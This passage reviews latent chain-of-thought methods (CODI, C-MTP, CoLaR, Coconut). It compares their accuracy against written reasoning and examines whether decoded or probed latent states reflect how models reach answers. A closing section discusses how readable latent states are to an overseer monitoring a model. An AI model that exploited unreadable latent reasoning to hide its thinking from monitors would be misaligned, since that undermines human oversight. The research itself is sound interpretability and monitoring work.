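On equations, C-MTP loses six or seven points for each extra token per state. At four tokens per state, it uses about as many states as CODI but scores 12 points lower. But C-MTP trains faster. When Yerram and colleagues gave it twice as many examples, so that both methods trained for the same time, C-MTP at four tokens per state beat CODI at every training budget they tried. Which method compresses better therefore depends on how much data and computing time there is.

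The answer also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the written chain scored 68.2%, C-MTP at two tokens per state scored 50.6%, and CODI scored 44.5%. Shortening the chain to less than half its length lowered the score by at least 17 points on Qwen, compared with about nine on the Llama model.

Tan and colleagues report that CoLaR shortened reasoning chains by 53.3% with a 4.8% loss of accuracy, and that it was 14.1% more accurate than earlier latent methods at similar compression. Shen and colleagues hadn't released the code for CODI at the time, so Tan and colleagues compared CoLaR with their own version of it. But when Yerram and colleagues used the official code, CODI scored 53.0% and CoLaR 29.6% with about the same number of states. They think differences between the two versions of CODI probably explain the disagreement.

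CoLaR trains on a mix of spans of one to five tokens, so a user can choose the span length at test time, whereas CODI's number of states is fixed before training.

The second is a reward that favours short chains. Tan and colleagues use GRPO, but divide each attempt's relative score by its number of latent states and answer tokens. If a correct attempt has a relative score of 1, each position gets 0.25 when there are four and 0.1 when there are ten. Short attempts therefore get the strongest reinforcement when they are correct and the strongest penalty when they are wrong, which encourages the model to reason for longer when it fails. On MATH, this training raised accuracy by up to 5.4% and made the latent chains 82.8% shorter. Apparently, learning to imitate written chains had left the model with many latent steps it didn't need.

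### Why a fixed number of states suits wordy chains

When the training chains changed from equations to sentences, CODI lost 5 points, the written chain lost 8, and C-MTP lost 10 with two tokens per state and 15 with four. CODI used six states for both kinds of chain, while C-MTP with two tokens per state went from 12 states to 34.

C-MTP has to predict every word of a sentence, while CODI's states only have to produce the right activation before the answer, so CODI's training can drop the wording. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-2, where CODI scored 35.3% after training on sentences, compared with 34.8% for the written chain and only 3.2% for stepwise internalisation. On CommonsenseQA, Yerram and colleagues found that CODI beat the written chain.

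A fixed number of states doesn't always work for chains written in sentences, though. In Kuzina and colleagues' tests with the half-billion-parameter Qwen, CODI did worse on these chains than a model that used no chain.

### How errors build up in spans

C-MTP samples the tokens of a span separately, which can produce arithmetic errors such as 3*3=99. Yerram and colleagues found these errors especially where a span boundary fell inside an expression.

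The same error rate per span does far more damage in a longer chain. If each span has a 2% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a chain of 12 spans avoids such errors 78% of the time, and a chain of 34 spans 50% of the time. A chain of 350 tokens has 175 spans at two tokens per state, and avoids them only 3% of the time. The real risk is lower, because most spans in a long explanation contain no numbers.

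Yerram and colleagues also blame C-MTP's training, in which the model never has to continue from its own spans. That can't be the whole explanation, because models that write their chains are also trained without continuing from their own output. CODI avoids this problem because it produces its own states during training as well as at inference.

### Realistic chains

Both kinds of training chain on GSM8k are short. In July 2026, Yerram and colleagues published a comparison that added chains closer to what a language model writes by itself. They had each model solve the training problems in the MATH competition dataset and kept its correct solutions, which averaged about 350 tokens. For the pens problem, such a chain would restate the facts from the question, number the steps, and explain each calculation with its units.

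On MATH, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored about 53% with a written chain and only about 12–15% with CODI or C-MTP. The Llama model had a similar drop, and the latent methods reached 30–35% of the written chain's accuracy. On equation chains, both methods had reached 86% of the written chain's accuracy.

C-MTP's mistakes followed the earlier pattern. It usually got the words right but made arithmetic errors, dropped signs and numbers, or produced malformed expressions. CODI doesn't predict spans, so it must have failed for another reason. Having too few states doesn't seem to explain it, even though ten states had to replace 350 tokens. When Yerram and colleagues raised the number of states from 10 to 20, CODI's score fell from 9.9% to 7.9% on one of their two models and from 14.5% to 13.0% on the other. With 6 states, it scored 8.5% on the first model.

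Yerram and colleagues conclude that tests with short, simplified chains overstate how useful latent reasoning is in practice. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show that longer chains cause the drop, because the problems are also harder and the training set is much smaller. MATH has about 7,500 training problems, compared with 385,000 in GSM8k-Aug, and they used only the MATH problems that the model could already solve. Their own tests show that CODI needs a lot of data.

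The written-chain model also had an easier task, because it trained on its own solutions and only had to keep doing what it could already do. The latent methods had to learn a new way of reasoning from a few thousand examples. Training all the methods on the same GSM8k problems, with equal numbers of equations, sentences and realistic chains, would show how much of the drop comes from length.

Suleymanzade's *Limits of Continuous Chain of Thought* comes closer to isolating the effect of chain length. In one test, a model multiplies a sequence of matrices, so the length of the chain can change while the type of problem stays the same. The other test uses 100,000 GSM8k examples with two to five different solutions per question. In both, written reasoning held up as the chains got longer, while continuous thoughts and models that had internalised their reasoning got worse. Suleymanzade blames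 training objectives that give too little guidance on the intermediate steps. This explanation is consistent with CODI's results on problems with more steps.

Yerram and colleagues suggest having the model switch between latent states and text. LT-Tuning already mixes the two, but it shortened the written text by less than a quarter, and counting the latent states would make the saving smaller.

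## Does a decodable state show how the model reached its answer?

When latent states replace a written chain, the steps are no longer visible, so researchers try to recover them by translating the states into text. Suppose that $z_2$ in the pens problem translates to 31. The conclusion that the model subtracted 5 from 36 and doubled the result combines three claims: that the state can be read, that the reading matches a correct solution, and that the model used the value to reach 62. A model could hold 31 in $z_2$ and still get 62 by subtracting 10 from 72, or directly from the question.

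### What CODI's states decode to

Shen and colleagues decoded each of CODI's states as if the model were about to write a token, multiplying the state by the word embeddings and listing the five tokens with the highest scores. In their worked example, the intermediate results 20, 7 and 27 appeared in that order, with states that decoded to nothing meaningful between them, and the answer was 9. They suggest that the model needs more than one pass for each calculation, so some states are only transitional. They also found that the operands were often among the earlier positions each state attended to most, but the operators weren't visible.

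To test whether this pattern was general, they compared the decoded results with the reference solution on the problems that CODI answered correctly. The results matched in 97.1% of problems with one step, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. If a problem counts as a match only when every result appears, longer chains would match less often even if each result were just as easy to read. Finding each result 91% of the time would give about 83% for two steps and 75% for three.

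The test is lenient. Six states with five tokens each give 30 candidates per problem, and intermediate results in grade-school problems are often small numbers, so some matches will be coincidences. But it is too strict in one respect, because a model that solved the pens problem with 72 as an intermediate result would count as a mismatch.

Counting only correct answers is a bigger problem, because the wrong answers are the ones that could show whether the decoded values matter, and GPT-2 with CODI gets more than half of GSM8k wrong. If the states held the right intermediate results just as often when the answer was wrong, holding them wouldn't explain why the model succeeds. If a state decoded to 30 where the reference has 31, and the model then gave the answer that follows from 30, that would suggest the model uses the value. Counting only correct answers also probably raises the match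 rates, since a model that gets the right answer is more likely to have had the right numbers along the way.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the decoded numbers account for CODI's accuracy. They trained GPT-2 to write chains of only intermediate results, like those they had decoded, and it scored 34.0% on GSM8k. Adding the operators raised the score to 35.7%, eight points below CODI. They conclude that CODI learns more from its teacher than the decoded results contain. That may be right, but the models were also trained differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much the decoding misses.

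### Similar readings from other models

Decodable intermediate results aren't by themselves evidence of CODI's particular way of reasoning, because a model that doesn't reason that way can produce them too. Aswal and colleagues used the same method to decode several GPT-2 models, including one that went through Coconut's training stages with learned pause tokens in place of continuous thoughts, so no state was ever fed back. Its states decoded to intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did, although it solved only 26.4% of GSM8k and CODI solved 41.8%.

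CODI's alternation between results and meaningless states also appeared, with different strength and timing, in a model trained only to write its chains, never with latent positions. The pattern may therefore come from training on written equations or from the decoding method. In every model, the match between each state and the step at the same position became much weaker later in the chain, which counts against the idea that the states record the solution in order.

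Aswal and colleagues found the same problem with the ProsQA evidence for parallel search. The pause-token model, which has no feedback loop, showed the same narrowing toward the right category that Hao and colleagues had taken as a sign of search. A version of Coconut that sometimes trained on examples from other stages did feed its states back, but it showed the reverse, with high probability on the candidates early and less later.

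Because of these controls, the readings can't be used as evidence that the feedback loop, or CODI's training, produced a special kind of reasoning. The controls don't prove that CODI ignores its decodable results. The pause-token model may use its own, since removing its pauses lowered its GSM8k accuracy from 26.4% to 21.4%.

### Chen and colleagues' probe

Reading off the nearest tokens finds only information stored in the same form as word embeddings. Chen and colleagues use a more flexible method, the Unified Latent Probe. A *probe* is a separate network trained to extract information from a model with fixed weights.

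For each written step, Chen and colleagues take the state at the last latent position that stands for it. A linear layer transforms the state, and a GPT-2 decoder predicts the step from it, much as SIM-CoT's decoder does. A lower average loss per token means that the decoder can recover more of the step. The researchers pool the states from all their models into one dataset to probe every model in the same way.

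They also tried two smaller probes, a two-layer network and a two-layer transformer with four attention heads. Both ranked the models in the same order. The accuracies here are for GPT-2 on GSM8k:

| How the latent states were trained | Accuracy, % | Loss, small transformer | Loss, two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages, with reconstruction | 34.9 | 0.375 | 1.310 |
| Stages only | 31.2 | 0.722 | 1.755 |
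| Answer only, with reconstruction | 18.2 | 0.775 | 1.806 |
| Answer only | 18.3 | 0.824 | 1.861 |
| Answer only, with averaged embeddings | 13.1 | 1.049 | 2.145 |
| Stages, with averaged embeddings | 23.2 | 1.097 | 2.194 |

Chen and colleagues call the relationship between accuracy and recoverability an "information-performance binding" and say that the information in the latent chain strictly limits accuracy. The two most accurate models do have the most recoverable steps. But the model in the last row is more accurate than all three that trained on answers alone, even though its states are the hardest to decode. The rank correlation between accuracy and recoverability is 0.6, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With six models, chance alone would give a correlation at least that high about one time in eight.

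The comparison also favours models trained with a reconstruction loss, which rewards almost exactly what the probe measures. The top model's low probe loss therefore shows mainly that its training worked. Without that model, the rank correlation drops to 0.3. Another weakness is that the probe, like SIM-CoT's decoder, can do some of the arithmetic itself.

A fairer comparison is between staged and answer-only training, neither of which optimises for decodability. Staged training had a lower probe loss and was 13 points more accurate, and the two methods ranked the same way on ProntoQA. But the higher accuracy could itself explain the lower probe loss. The written steps contain correct results, so a model that calculates correctly more often will have states that match them better, whether or not it uses those states to answer. Comparing solved and unsolved problems within one model would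 help separate decodability from accuracy.

The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from six GPT-2 models trained on GSM8k-Aug and two more comparisons on ProntoQA. Chen and colleagues list the small model and the limited range of tasks among the study's limitations.

### Zeroing one state at a time

To test whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, did this with Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, the one-billion-parameter Llama and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who extended CODI's activation match.) Each model had six latent states. In each run, the researchers replaced one with zeros, let the model recompute every later state, and recorded whether the final answer changed.

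On GSM8k, zeroing a single state changed between about 10% and 20% of answers for several models, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The effect depended on the state's position, and in several models it peaked in the middle of the sequence. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's on the same underlying model, and the larger models' answers changed less often.

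A vector of zeros is an unusual input, so some of its effects could come from disrupting the model. To check, Li and colleagues tried replacing the state with an average state and adding various kinds of noise, using CODI on Llama. The changes that altered the state substantially gave similar patterns across the six positions. These replacements are much milder than the noise in Cui and colleagues' tests, so they are less likely to break the output altogether.

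The states therefore influence the answers, but the flip rate doesn't show that the states improve accuracy, because a change from wrong to right counts the same as a change from right to wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' swapping test, some of Llama 3's answers changed but its accuracy stayed the same. The contrast between the datasets may also come partly from their answer formats, because a GSM8K answer can change to any other number while a CommonsenseQA answer can only change to one of four other options.

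Li and colleagues also stopped each model after one to six states and made it answer immediately. On CommonsenseQA, the share of problems solved rose over the first few states and then levelled off, while on GSM8k it often kept rising until the sixth. But they counted a problem as solved if the model had been right at any stopping point so far, so this share could not fall, even when a later state turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

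### Which states influence which

Li and colleagues then measured how the effect of a change spreads. They zeroed one state, made the model answer after a later one, and calculated how much its probabilities for the correct answer's tokens had shifted. They did the same with written chains, dividing each into at most six steps and altering the hidden state at the end of a step.

In written chains, at least 60% of the influence was between neighbouring steps. With six steps, 5 of the 15 pairs are neighbours, so evenly spread influence would give 33%. In the latent models, much less of the influence was between neighbours and more of it skipped steps. In Coconut, an early state often affected the answer more than it affected any later state.

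This makes it harder to read the states as a chain in which each leads to the next, but it doesn't prove that early states feed directly into late ones. Coconut and CODI can normally attend to every earlier state when they answer, so zeroing $z_1$ can change the answer after $z_6$ without changing what $z_6$ contributes.

Another of their experiments shows how much a reading depends on the method. They used the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA that the model answered both ways under repeated random sampling. When they scored "yes" and "no" as continuations of a fixed answer phrase, the model strongly favoured one from early on, while a probe on the same states gave both answers substantial support until the last step. They take this to mean that the states still hold the alternative after the output has settled. But a probe that can't predict the model's answer would also put both near 50%,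 so the result could just mean that the probe found little information.

### Removing, copying and amplifying states

Aswal and colleagues altered the six states both one at a time and all together. They also repeated their GPT-2 removal test on the one-billion-parameter Llama and got similar results. On GSM8k, Coconut's accuracy fell from 33.2% to 12.1% and CODI's from 44.6% to 23.5%, while neither changed on ProsQA.

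In the test of copying states between questions, copying all of GPT-2's GSM8k states together restored much of the original output, but copying a single state had only a small effect. No single state seems to hold the solution, which fits the modest effect of zeroing one at a time. So we learn little about how much the answer depends on $z_2$ by decoding 31 from it.

The results were different with Llama. Copying all of CODI's states still restored much of the original output, but copying all of Coconut's restored almost nothing, even though removing them lowered the model's score by 21 points. Coconut may need something in those positions but get little information about the question from them, as happened with the visual reasoning model RoT.

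Finally, Aswal and colleagues looked for the parts of each state that matter most. For every latent position, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to the state on many problems and found the few directions that accounted for 95% of the gradients' total squared size. They then changed only that part of the state:

$$z' = z + (\alpha-1)\,BB^{\top}z,$$

where the columns of $B$ are the chosen directions. Setting $\alpha=0$ removes this part, $\alpha=1$ leaves it alone, and larger values amplify it, up to 100 times. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random directions.

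On GSM8k, removing the chosen directions lowered accuracy in every GPT-2 model, while removing random ones did nothing, which is good evidence that the influence lies in a small part of the state. Amplifying either set changed answers about equally often, so amplification doesn't help much in identifying which directions matter there. On ProsQA, removing the chosen directions did not affect accuracy, but strongly amplifying them changed more answers than amplifying random ones, for both Coconut and the pause-token model. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use their states to varying degrees and that even a state that seems bypassed can influence the answer. But a state amplified up to 100 times is far from anything the model normally produces, so the ProsQA result shows that the later layers can respond to these directions without showing that they ordinarily use them.

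Aswal and colleagues point out that these directions show where the answer is sensitive to changes in the state, but not what the state means there. In principle, the part of $z_2$ that decodes as 31 could lie entirely outside them. Neither study tests whether changing a decoded value changes the answer to match. In the pens problem, that test would be to edit $z_2$ so that it holds 37 instead of 31, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model answers 74. If it still answered 62, the model would not be using the 31 that can be decoded from the state.

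### Readability to an overseer

The same gap affects anyone who wants to oversee a model by reading its latent states. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, found that stronger supervision of the states, as in SIM-CoT, didn't necessarily make a model easier to oversee than weaker supervision, as in CODI. The kind of task and the overseer's access to the model's internal activations mattered more, although the study covered only one kind of behaviour in a single one-billion-parameter model.
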